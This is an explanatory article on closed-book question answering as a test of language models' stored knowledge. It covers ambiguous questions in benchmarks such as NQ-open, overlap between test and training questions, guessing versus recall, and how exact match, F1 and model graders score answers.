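# Closed-book question answering as a test of what language models know, and the problem of ambiguous questions

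## Answering questions without looking anything up

Closed-book question answering tests what a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, knows. Researchers ask the model a factual question, such as "What metal has the highest melting point?", and give it no document, search tool or database to consult. The answer can come only from what training left in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The facts a model can produce or recognise from its parameters alone are called its parametric knowledge. Developers use these tests to compare how reliably their models state facts, and academic researchers use them to study what a model retains from its training text.

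### Language models and their training

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Given "Dante was born in", it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a whole sequence:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

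Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Some models, such as Google's BERT (2018), instead predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

The parameters turn the input into these probabilities. T5, a Google model used in much of the early closed-book work, had up to 11 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion. Pre-training sets their values. A program has the model predict hidden or upcoming words in an enormous body of text, and after each attempt it shifts the parameters slightly to make the right word more probable. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020), Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer give the example of a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882 with several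 words blanked out. Filling such gaps well takes some knowledge of Roosevelt, so training that improves the guesses tends to leave that knowledge in the parameters in some form. Roberts and colleagues point out that the knowledge is spread through the parameters in a way they cannot explain, and that nothing in the procedure guarantees the model will learn any particular fact. Since a person cannot look up a fact in the parameters, the way to find out whether the model has learned it is to ask the model.

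A model fresh from pre-training only continues text, and it may well continue a question with another question. Researchers can get it to answer in two ways. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of labelled examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and changes its parameters. Prompting puts instructions in the input without changing the parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot prompting (an instruction and no examples), one-shot (one worked example) and few-shot (usually 10 to 100 worked examples, as many as fit in the input). The paper describes prompting as a stricter closed-book test than fine-tuning because the model gets no training on the question set.

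A model's score can depend heavily on how researchers prompt it. On WebQuestions, a set of questions drawn from Google's search suggestions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with an instruction alone, 25.3% with one example and 41.5% with many. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, its score rose only from 64.3% with an instruction alone to 71.2% with many examples. GPT-3 had the same parameters, and so the same stored facts, in every run, which means that most of the 27-point gain on WebQuestions must have come from something other than extra knowledge. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the examples helped it adapt. These results are from 2020, and later models have long overtaken GPT-3, but any closed-book score still partly reflects how well the model grasps what sort of answer the test requires.

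### With a passage, with a library, with nothing

Closed-book question answering is the most restrictive of three related tasks. In reading comprehension, the model receives a passage with the question and has to find the answer in it. In open-domain question answering, the question can be about anything, and the system usually has to find a suitable passage itself; one such system searched more than 13 million blocks of Wikipedia text. Roberts and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam, in which the student may consult sources but must know where to look. They named the closed-book task after an exam in which the student has no sources and can use only what he or she memorised beforehand. "Open-book" now often covers supplied passages as well as retrieved ones, because in both cases the answer can come from text the model can read.

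The comparison with a closed-book exam is limited because a student knows roughly what the exam will cover and can revise it, whereas pre-training does not target particular facts. The model learns to predict words, and whether a fact ends up in its parameters is a by-product of that training.

Test suites still keep the tasks apart. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored models from that year on separate sets of questions: one came with documents, another required a search tool, and a third allowed no tools. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.1% of the closed-book questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6%. The order reversed when the models had to write an answer supported by a supplied document, with o3 scoring 36.2% and Claude 62.1%. This reversal shows that working from a document and recalling facts without one are different abilities, which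 is a good reason to test them separately. The absolute closed-book scores are less meaningful, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately kept questions that a group of open-source models had found hard.

### From blanks to questions

Before the closed-book task had a name, researchers tested language models' stored facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built a test called LAMA (language model analysis). They took facts as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turned most of them into sentences like "Dante was born in ___" using a hand-written template for each relation. They then checked how highly a model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. The larger version of BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3% of some 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata.

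Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that their method could test only answers one token long and used a single template for each relation. Because another wording might have drawn out a fact that this one missed, they treated their results as a lower bound on what the models knew. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how much the wording can matter. When a sentence about the film *War Horse* used the phrase "directed by", a model correctly filled in Steven Spielberg. When the sentence began with "The director of" instead, the model filled in Keanu Reeves, and a third version produced Christopher Nolan.

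Using full questions removed the limit on answer length, since a model like T5 can write an answer of any length. Roberts and colleagues also wanted to measure knowledge on a task that people actually need done, whereas earlier probes had imitated the pre-training task. The results still depend on wording, because a model that fails on one phrasing of a question might succeed on another.

The standard scoring rule for free-form answers to these question sets is exact match. A model scores 1 if its answer, after lowercasing and removing articles, punctuation and extra spaces, is identical to one of the reference answers (those listed as correct in the test), and 0 otherwise. For example, "the lungs" matches "lungs", but "to the lungs" does not.

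### Who wrote the questions, and what they knew

Three question sets dominated the early closed-book work, and their questions have very different origins.

In 2019 Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues released *Natural Questions*, a set of anonymised Google queries of eight words or more that several people had typed within a short period, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair". They kept a query if a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five search results. An annotator looked for the answer on that page, marking a long answer (usually a paragraph) and, where possible, a short one ("jet-black" for the Booth question). The set was therefore made for reading comprehension, with the page as part of the task.

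Closed-book researchers use a version of Natural Questions, often called NQ-open, that Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) introduced in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. They kept only the questions with short answers, dropped answers of more than five tokens and discarded the Wikipedia page, leaving each question with a list of acceptable answer strings.

WebQuestions also draws its questions from search behaviour, starting with "Where was Barack Obama born?" and following Google's automatic suggestions from one question to the next. Paid workers could answer each question only with entries from a single page of Freebase, a database of facts. As a result, some of the reference answers are odd. The recorded answer to what James Madison is most famous for is "President of the United States", so a model that named his part in writing the Bill of Rights would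 score zero.

For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered about 95,000 question-answer pairs, written by people for fun, from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The questions average 14 words, and many contain several clues. One asks for the person who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City; any of the three clues might be enough to identify Brigham Young.

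The table gives the sets in the form in which Lee and colleagues prepared them for testing without a supplied passage.

| Question set | Source of the questions | Did the writer know the answer? | Test questions | Example, with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open | Google searches | No | 3,610 | What "zip" stands for in "zip code" (Zone Improvement Plan) |
| WebQuestions | Google search suggestions | No | 2,032 | Which airport is closer to downtown Houston (William P. Hobby Airport) |
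| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz-league websites | Yes | 11,313 | What L. Frank Baum, author of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, called his Hollywood home (Ozcot) |

How clear a question is depends partly on whether its writer knew the answer. A quiz writer starts from the answer and can check whether the clues also fit something else. According to *Quizbowl* (2019), a paper on the American quiz competition of that name, the competition's question writers make sure that a description fits only one answer, sometimes by naming wrong answers to exclude them. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, quote a question that describes the television doctor Gregory House as living at number 221B but not being Sherlock Holmes.

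People who type a question into a search engine often don't know that it has several possible answers, so they leave out the detail that would separate them. The result is an ambiguous question, one with two or more reasonable interpretations that lead to different correct answers. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger found an example in Natural Questions, "what year did the us hockey team won the olympics", whose reference answers are 1960 and 1980. The men's ice hockey team won in those years, but the women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and field hockey is also an Olympic sport. The reference answers made sense alongside the original Wikipedia page, which was about the men's ice hockey team. NQ-open keeps the answers but not the page, so a closed-book model that replies "1998" is marked wrong even though its answer is correct for the women's team.

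Kwiatkowski and colleagues had tried to keep ambiguous questions out. Before seeing the page, their annotators judged each question and were to reject it if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible or based on a false assumption. They rejected 14% of questions for these reasons. But an annotator who has never heard of the women's hockey team will not notice that the question could mean either the men's or the women's team, and annotators spent an average of only 80 seconds on the whole annotation.

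Boyd-Graber and Börschinger object less to ambiguous questions, which are part of how people search, than to scoring them as if they had one meaning. A system then earns points for sharing the unstated assumptions of the people who built the dataset, which is a serious objection to using search queries to measure knowledge. Quiz questions have a different weakness. Lee and colleagues note that they contain hints that someone who really needed the information would not supply, and if a model answers "Brigham Young", we can't tell which of the three clues it recognised. Quiz questions still seem better for finding out what a model has stored, because their answers are at least settled, but search queries are closer to what a chatbot's users will type.

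Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, describe TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, meaning that modern models score too high on them for the results to tell the best models apart. Newer tests cover more obscure facts and have more carefully designed questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) presents a set in which every question must be unambiguous and have exactly one correct answer. It tests facts in several formats, including sentence completion, closed-book questions and multiple choice, because in all closed-book testing it is unclear what a right or wrong answer reveals about what the model stored in training. Requiring a single correct answer avoids, but does not solve, the problem of what should count as correct when a question has several readings and the answer key records only one.

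## What a correct answer shows about stored knowledge

Suppose a model in a closed-book test answers "Florence" when someone asks where the poet Dante was born. The question does not mention Florence, so the answer must have come from the model's parameters. Researchers usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that pre-training stored this particular fact about Dante. But the model may have guessed, since Florence is a likely birthplace for an Italian poet. It may have derived the answer from other stored facts, such as where Dante's parents lived. And if the researchers fine-tuned it on sample questions before the test, it may have learned the answer from one of those.

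### The T5 experiment

The experiment that gave closed-book question answering its name showed how well a model could answer questions without looking anything up, though it did little to distinguish between these possibilities. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of T5, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, on the training questions of NQ-open, WebQuestions and TriviaQA. The input was the question alone, and the target was the text of the answer.

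Some T5 models also went through an extra 100,000 steps of pre-training with salient span masking. The blanks in T5's ordinary pre-training fall at random, and grammar alone is enough to fill many of them. In salient span masking, each blank hides a name or a date in a sentence from Wikipedia, so filling it usually requires factual knowledge.

The table gives exact-match scores in per cent. TriviaQA has two columns because most earlier work reported results on its public development questions, while the official test answers are private. The last row is DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval), an open-book system from the same year that searched Wikipedia and extracted answers from the passages it found.

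| System | NQ-open | WebQuestions | TriviaQA, development | TriviaQA, official test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 | 29.1 |
| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 | 35.9 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 43.4 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| T5, 11 billion, with masked names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 | 60.5 |
| T5.1.1, about 11 billion, with masked names and dates | 35.2 | 42.8 | 51.9 | 61.6 |
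| DPR (open-book) | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 | – |

The best closed-book model narrowly beat DPR on WebQuestions and trailed it by about six points on the other two sets. It also beat, on all three sets, the open-book system that Lee and colleagues had published a year earlier. This was surprising in 2020. A hand check of T5's rejected answers suggested that exact match understated its scores.

In the table, scores rise steadily with size across the four T5 models. All four were trained on the same text and questions, so the rise suggests that larger models retained more. T5.1.1 was pre-trained only on unlabelled text, whereas the original T5 was also trained on reading comprehension and other tasks. Before salient span masking, the two scored almost the same (32.8% and 32.6% on NQ-open), so training on those tasks can't explain the results.

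The gain from masking names and dates is harder to interpret. When Roberts and colleagues continued training on the same Wikipedia sentences but masked random stretches of text instead, the scores did not improve noticeably. The gain therefore depended on training the model to produce the names and dates. The scores don't show whether that training stored new facts or made old ones easier to produce.

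### Questions the model had already seen

A larger model can also remember more of its fine-tuning questions, which matters because many test questions nearly repeat them. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from each of the three sets by hand. They found that 32.5% of the NQ-open questions, 33.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 27.5% of the WebQuestions questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. Most of the duplicates differed by only a word or two. For example, the test set includes "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and the training set includes "who played pink in the movie the wall". Test questions that were new often still had an answer that appeared in the training set. Between 58% and 72% of all test questions had such an answer.

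An 11-billion-parameter T5 with salient span masking scored 36.6% on NQ-open in this study, slightly more than before because it had also trained on the development questions. It correctly answered 77.2% of repeated questions, 22.2% of new questions with familiar answers, and 9.4% of new questions with new answers. Repeated questions made up about a third of the test, so they account for roughly 70% of the model's correct answers.

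The 9.4% probably underestimates what T5 had kept from pre-training. Common answers such as countries and famous people are likely to appear in the training set as well, so the remaining questions tend to have unusual answers. The score of DPR, which had access to Wikipedia, also fell from 69.4% on repeated questions to 19.3% on entirely new ones. T5 may well have stored the answers to many repeated questions before fine-tuning, but we can't tell how many from the headline score. Lewis and colleagues showed that a respectable score required little knowledge by writing a program that found the most similar training question and returned its answer. It scored 26.7% on NQ-open, slightly above the 26.5% of BART, another pre-trained model of the period, which they had fine-tuned in the usual way.

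Fine-tuning a model that has had no pre-training can show that pre-training is necessary, but not that facts from pre-training supplied the answers. In *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a network built like the smallest T5 but with random starting values. It scored 0.4% on Natural Questions, against 26.3% for the pre-trained T5. But a network that has never learned English can't recognise that two questions mean the same thing, so it also can't exploit test questions that repeat training questions. Pre-training might have contributed mainly the skill of matching the two. In Lewis and colleagues' study, a program that only compared the words of the questions scored 22.2%.

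Results on a set with few repeated questions make this worry more serious. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) tested BART on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set about Wikipedia passages, without showing it the passages. Only about 1% of SQuAD's test questions repeat a training question. BART scored 1.5% there, compared with 23% to 30% on the three older sets. Of its 609 correct answers on WebQuestions, 604 also appeared as answers in the training set. For BART, at least, the closed-book score mostly reflected what it had learned in fine-tuning.

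Researchers now usually prompt a model instead of fine-tuning it on the question set, which removes this source of answers. But test questions also circulate on the web, so they and their answers can still end up in the pre-training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched very large text collections for benchmark questions and traced the copies to online quizzes, to blogs and papers that quote a question as an example, and to benchmarks that took their questions from the web. In a large majority of the contaminated cases, both the question and the correct answer appeared.

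Having test questions in the training data is less damaging for a factual test than for a test of reasoning. A web page that contains the question of which river runs through Norwich, along with the answer, conveys the same fact as an encyclopaedia entry. But the model may have learned only to complete that one string of words. Rewording the question is the obvious check, but a lower score after rewording is weak evidence of contamination, since some of the change may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often fail on the original wording and then succeed on a paraphrase, whereas memorised test questions alone should cause failures mainly on the paraphrases.

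### Guesses and deductions

How easily a model can guess depends on the kind of fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata about 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. PopQA records the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how much the web discusses that subject. This helps reveal guessing, because a model that has to remember a fact should do better on well-known subjects, whose facts appear more often in its training data. Accuracy rose with popularity for questions about directors. For questions that ask for a country, accuracy was high but did not depend on popularity. The models were probably using clues in the names, much as a person might assume that somebody called Giuseppe is Italian. For questions with few possible answers, they also tended to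 give the most common one, such as red for a colour.

The network may also produce guesses differently from recalled facts. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) sorted a model's predictions for fill-in-the-blank sentences into exact recall, rules of thumb, guesswork and generic language modelling, then traced which parts of the network each kind depended on. Exact recall relied on components in the middle layers, while guesses and rules of thumb depended more on later layers, at the last word before the blank. Earlier studies had pooled all correct predictions as if they were recalled facts.

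A test's designers can make lucky guesses rare by choosing questions with many possible answers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. If a model knows only that the year falls between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possible answers, and picking one takes about 9 bits of information (2⁹ = 512). A model guessing at random would be right about once in 500 attempts, compared with half the time on a yes-or-no question. Because a computer scientist's field of research is easy to guess, Li requires a model answering that question to also name a genuine paper, system, employer or co-author.

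Li excludes questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as the systematic names of chemical elements. Deduction seems to help little with the rest. Among 100 openly available models, newer ones did not score significantly better than older ones of the same size (the estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month). Small models became much better at reasoning over the same period, so their scores should have risen if reasoning could supply the answers. This is good evidence about Li's questions, but not about older question sets, which nobody filtered this way. A quiz question with three clues, for example, leaves more room for deduction.

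### Training text with and without the answer

The most direct test is to look in the pre-training text. Companies rarely publish theirs, but nanochat, a family of small models, was trained on an open collection of about 97 million educational web pages. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) divided the questions in Natural Questions and SQuAD by whether this collection contains support for the answer. For each question, they retrieved the 100 most relevant pages and searched them for the reference answer. A string match can be accidental. For example, "South Carolina" may be the answer to a question about who won a basketball championship, but also appear in a page about a team's defeat there. So they had another language model read the surrounding text and judge whether it answered the question. They found support for 66.2% of the questions from Natural Questions and 70.9% of those from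 SQuAD.

A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters then answered the questions closed-book. On Natural Questions, it got 19.6% of the supported questions right and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. On SQuAD, it got 11.4% and 1.5% right. If the model had often guessed or deduced its answers, it should have scored higher on questions whose answers were missing from its training text. The search may have missed some pages that contained an answer, but that would raise the score on "unsupported" questions, so the real gap would be larger than the measured one.

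The unsupported questions are somewhat harder than the supported ones, and at least one is badly posed. It asks who won "last year's" championship, which no model could answer without knowing the year. But the difference in difficulty is too small to explain the more than sevenfold gap when the passage is absent. In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues supplied the original SQuAD passage with each question, and the same model answered 67.2% of the supported questions and 55.4% of the unsupported ones.

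The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, scored below 1% even on supported questions. Gu and colleagues suggest that models of this size lack the capacity to memorise the answers. That may be true, but these models also answered less than 9% of supported SQuAD questions when given the passage. Since they could barely answer from a text they were given, their scores below 1% don't show what they had stored.

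*NanoKnow* keeps the training text the same and varies the questions. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They trained pairs of models with the same design, settings and amount of text. One model in each pair learned from ordinary text. The other learned from text in which a program had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and works with labels such as PERSON74. A label stayed the same throughout a document but had no fixed meaning across documents, so the model could learn how sentences about people work without learning anything about a particular person, such as Dante.

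At 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model scored 34.7% closed-book on LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test, and the anonymised model scored 3.9%. On SQuAD without passages, they scored 33.4% and 1.8%. When the researchers supplied a text containing the answer, the anonymised model did slightly better than the ordinary one, scoring 48.5% against 43.2% on LAMA.

This works as a negative control, an experiment that removes the supposed cause of an effect, keeps other conditions the same and checks whether the effect disappears. If a closed-book score came mainly from fluency in English or familiarity with the form of the test, the anonymised model should have kept most of it, because it still had those abilities, but it lost nearly all of its score. Cohen and colleagues also found that the loss grew as they replaced more of the detected names. The average score on the two closed-book tests was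 34.1% for ordinary text, 20.9% with half the names replaced, 9.0% with three quarters replaced and 2.9% with all of them replaced. Hiding random words at the same rate lowered the average only to 28.7%, so general damage to the text does not explain the loss.

The researchers normally anonymised the test questions too, which made a question such as where PERSON74 was born impossible to answer. But when they gave the anonymised model the questions with the real names, its average was still 2.9%. A more serious limitation is that removing names also prevents guesses based on them. A model that has never seen Italian names can't guess that their owners come from Italy. The fine-tuning examples hid the names as well, so the model couldn't learn the answers to repeated questions from them. The control therefore rules out general language skill as the source of the answers, but not name-based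 guesses or answers learned in fine-tuning. *NanoKnow* is better evidence against guessing, because its models had learned from ordinary text and could guess.

### How often a fact must appear

The 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model still failed on about four in five of the supported questions from Natural Questions. One reason is that a single mention of an answer is rarely enough for a model to learn it. In *NanoKnow*, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers Gu and colleagues had found in more than 50 pages as on those whose answers they had found in one to five.

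Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) had found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the documents in a model's pre-training text that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, for example both Dante and Florence. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% for questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% for those with about 10,000. There was no threshold above which the model reliably knew a fact. The counts are approximate, since only about 60% of sampled documents contained relevant information, and a third contained enough to answer the question.

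People who could read the relevant passage did best on the questions with few documents, which suggests that rare facts don't make for harder questions. To test whether the number of documents causes the difference in models' accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues chose TriviaQA questions at each level of frequency, deleted all the documents they had counted for them (about 30% of the training text) and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. The new model did much worse than one trained on the full text on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had only ever had a few. This experiment removes particular facts but leaves the names in place, so it complements the anonymised models.

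Both early studies reached pessimistic conclusions about rare facts. On the 4,000 PopQA questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and the much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%, and some of the correct answers may have been guesses. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need around a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters to do well on questions about rare facts.

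Models have since become able to recall much more obscure facts. Li describes asking successive models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from a single year, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from multiple years. But even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify researchers with only 10 to 50 citations. A wrong answer about these researchers doesn't necessarily mean that the model stored nothing about them, because models can fail to recall rare facts that they have encoded.

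Recent work combines size and frequency in one formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and had the right details. For 16 models of known size, the following curve described the quality of the references:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text. The sigmoid function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the researchers fitted α, β and γ to the data. Because the two logarithms are added, a model's greater size can make up for a topic's rarity. A tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families, and a tenfold increase in scholarly works raised it by about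 0.08. Size and frequency explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S is a crude measure, because a topic with more publications also has more separate facts to learn.

Li likewise found a close relation between size and score across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Part of that relation comes from Li's decision to drop questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which makes scores rise more smoothly with size than they would on an unfiltered set.

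### Passages the model could recite

Counting documents shows only what a model has had the chance to learn. Before questioning BART, Wang and colleagues checked what it had retained. They trained it on a small number of SQuAD passages, then blanked out the words that answered the related questions and had BART restore them. A restoration counted as a success only if BART also reproduced the words that followed. They then fine-tuned BART on some questions about the passages and tested it on others. People judged whether the answers were right, and the table gives the results in per cent.

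| Passages taught | Blanks restored | Questions answered | Answered without the teaching | Answered when BART wrote out the passage first | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 10 |
| 160 | 72.6 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 20.4 | 93 |
| 547 | 66.3 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.8 | 306 |

The often-quoted 30% is three answers out of ten, so the larger groups are more informative. In those groups, BART could restore about two thirds or more of the missing answers, yet it answered fewer than 7% of the questions correctly, hardly better than without the teaching. When asked for the common abbreviation of Southern California, it answered "Southern California", although it had studied the sentence that gives the abbreviation as "SoCal".

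Wang and colleagues trained BART to write out the relevant passage before the answer, which tripled its score for 160 passages. They also found that fine-tuning on questions interfered with recitation, reducing the share of blanks BART could restore in the same passages from 72.6% to 10.9%. When they marked passages and questions with different labels throughout training, BART could still restore 51.4% after fine-tuning. The low figure without labels may therefore be more the result of mixing up the two tasks than of losing the facts.

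## Deciding whether a short answer matches the reference

To earn a point, a model must recall the fact and word its answer in a way that the scoring method accepts. People judged BART's answers in the SQuAD experiment, but human judgment is slow and expensive, so most tests use a program to compare answers with the reference.

### Exact match and partial credit

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference after normalisation. This rule can be generous. Roberts and colleagues point out that an answer on NQ-open needs to match only one reference, so "Ringo Starr" earns full marks on a question that asks for the members of the Beatles. More often the rule is too strict, because it gives no credit for a near miss.

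Many tests therefore report a second measure, token-level F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, found that exact match and F1 were the most common measures across ten sets of short-answer questions. F1 combines two fractions:

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

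If there are several references, the program keeps the highest F1. T5 was asked who plays Red in the television series *Orange Is the New Black*. The reference is "Kate Mulgrew", and T5 gave the actor's full name, "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew". The answer is correct, but the two strings share only one word, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. The exact-match score is 0.

F1 can also be high for a wrong answer. In an example from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and the answer "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 although it is a different claim about classes of computational problems. An answer of "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against "50–140 cm", although the two are equal. Bulian and colleagues collected human judgments of thousands of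 answers that exact match had rejected. Among those with an F1 above zero, people accepted a similar proportion whether the F1 was low or high, so a score of 0.6 does not mean an answer is twice as good as one that scores 0.3.

### Checking the rejected answers by hand

To find out how far exact match had understated T5's score, Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that it had rejected.

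| Verdict | Answers | Example question | Reference | T5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 93 | What the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch | little warmth; warmth | confetti |
| Correct, but phrased differently | 20 | Who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black* | kate mulgrew | katherine kiernan maria mulgrew |
| Correct, but missing from the references | 20 | Where the US launches space shuttles from | florida | kennedy lc39b |
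| Unanswerable without knowing the date or source | 17 | Who is the secretary of state for Northern Ireland | karen bradley | james brokenshire |

They then removed the unanswerable questions and recalculated the score as 57.8%. The paper does not show the arithmetic, but starting from T5.1.1's test score of 35.2% gives a similar figure. Exact match rejected the other 64.8% of answers. If 40 in every 150 rejections were mistakes, another 17.3% of the answers were correct, for a total of 52.5%. The unanswerable questions, at 17 in every 150 rejections, make up 7.3% of the test. Removing them leaves 92.7% of the questions, so the new score is 52.5 / 92.7, or 56.6%. The published figure is slightly higher because Roberts and colleagues started from their own validation score, which by the same arithmetic must have been about 36.8%.

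Nobody checked the answers that exact match had accepted, so any mistakes among them still count as correct. Some of those answers probably belonged to unanswerable questions, and removing such questions only when T5's answer was marked wrong favours T5. The rise to 52.5% is therefore more trustworthy than the last four points, which came from removing these questions, although a sample of 150 leaves a margin of about five points either way. Even at the low end of that range, exact match had missed more than a quarter of T5's correct answers.

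### Why closed-book answers lose more

The reference answers in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia pages, so a system that copies its answers from Wikipedia passages will often match them exactly, while a closed-book model has to word the answer itself.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured the difference on 301 questions from NQ-open. They compared InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that answered closed-book, with ten systems that read passages. Two people judged each answer without seeing the references, though they could use a search engine, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows four of the results in per cent. BEM is a version of BERT that Bulian and colleagues trained on their human judgments to predict whether an answer is as good as the reference. The next column uses InstructGPT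 as a model grader, which is a language model prompted to judge whether an answer agrees with the reference.

| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as grader | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, instruction only | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 worked examples | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR (copies from passages) | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² (writes answers from passages) | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

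Both versions of InstructGPT scored well below DPR by exact match but well above it when people judged the answers. The worked examples raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21 points but its human-judged score by only about 4, so they mainly taught it to answer in the short form that exact match rewards. This effect may also explain part of GPT-3's 27-point gain from examples on WebQuestions. The gap between exact match and human judgment was much smaller for systems that read passages. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found a gap of about ten points for another such system (59.2% by exact match and 68.9% by human judgment).

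The effect also appears when the same model answers with and without a passage. Gu and colleagues scored their nanochat models both by string matching and with a model grader. On the supported SQuAD questions, the 1.9-billion-parameter model's closed-book score was 11.4% by string matching and 17.3% with the grader. With the original passage, its scores were 67.2% and 73.6%. The string-matching score was therefore about a third lower than the grader's in the closed-book test, but less than a tenth lower when the model could copy from the passage.

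### What a model grader receives and returns

Model graders are now the standard way to match free-form answers to a reference. A typical prompt contains the question, the reference, the model's answer and some rules, and the grader replies with a single label. The grader can match "the FBI" to "Federal Bureau of Investigation" (an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026) without anyone listing every variant of the name.

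*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential grading prompt along with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short questions meant to have one indisputable answer. Under this prompt, the grader labels each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". An answer is correct if it contains all the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it. An answer is "not attempted" if it neither gives the reference answer in full nor contradicts it, which includes abstentions.

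Much of the prompt deals with answers that are more or less detailed than the reference. Of the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected in Kamalloo and colleagues' study, 15% differed from the reference in their level of detail. For example, "1960" and "July 4, 1960" are both correct answers to the question of when the United States flag gained its 50th star. Bulian and colleagues argue that an answer should pass if it gives the person asking at least as much relevant information as the reference, without adding anything misleading or a lot of unnecessary material. By this standard, more detail is usually acceptable, but less detail is acceptable only if the missing part doesn't matter to the question. If the question asks what type of teachers are retiring and the reference is "secondary school teachers", then "secondary school" is acceptable.

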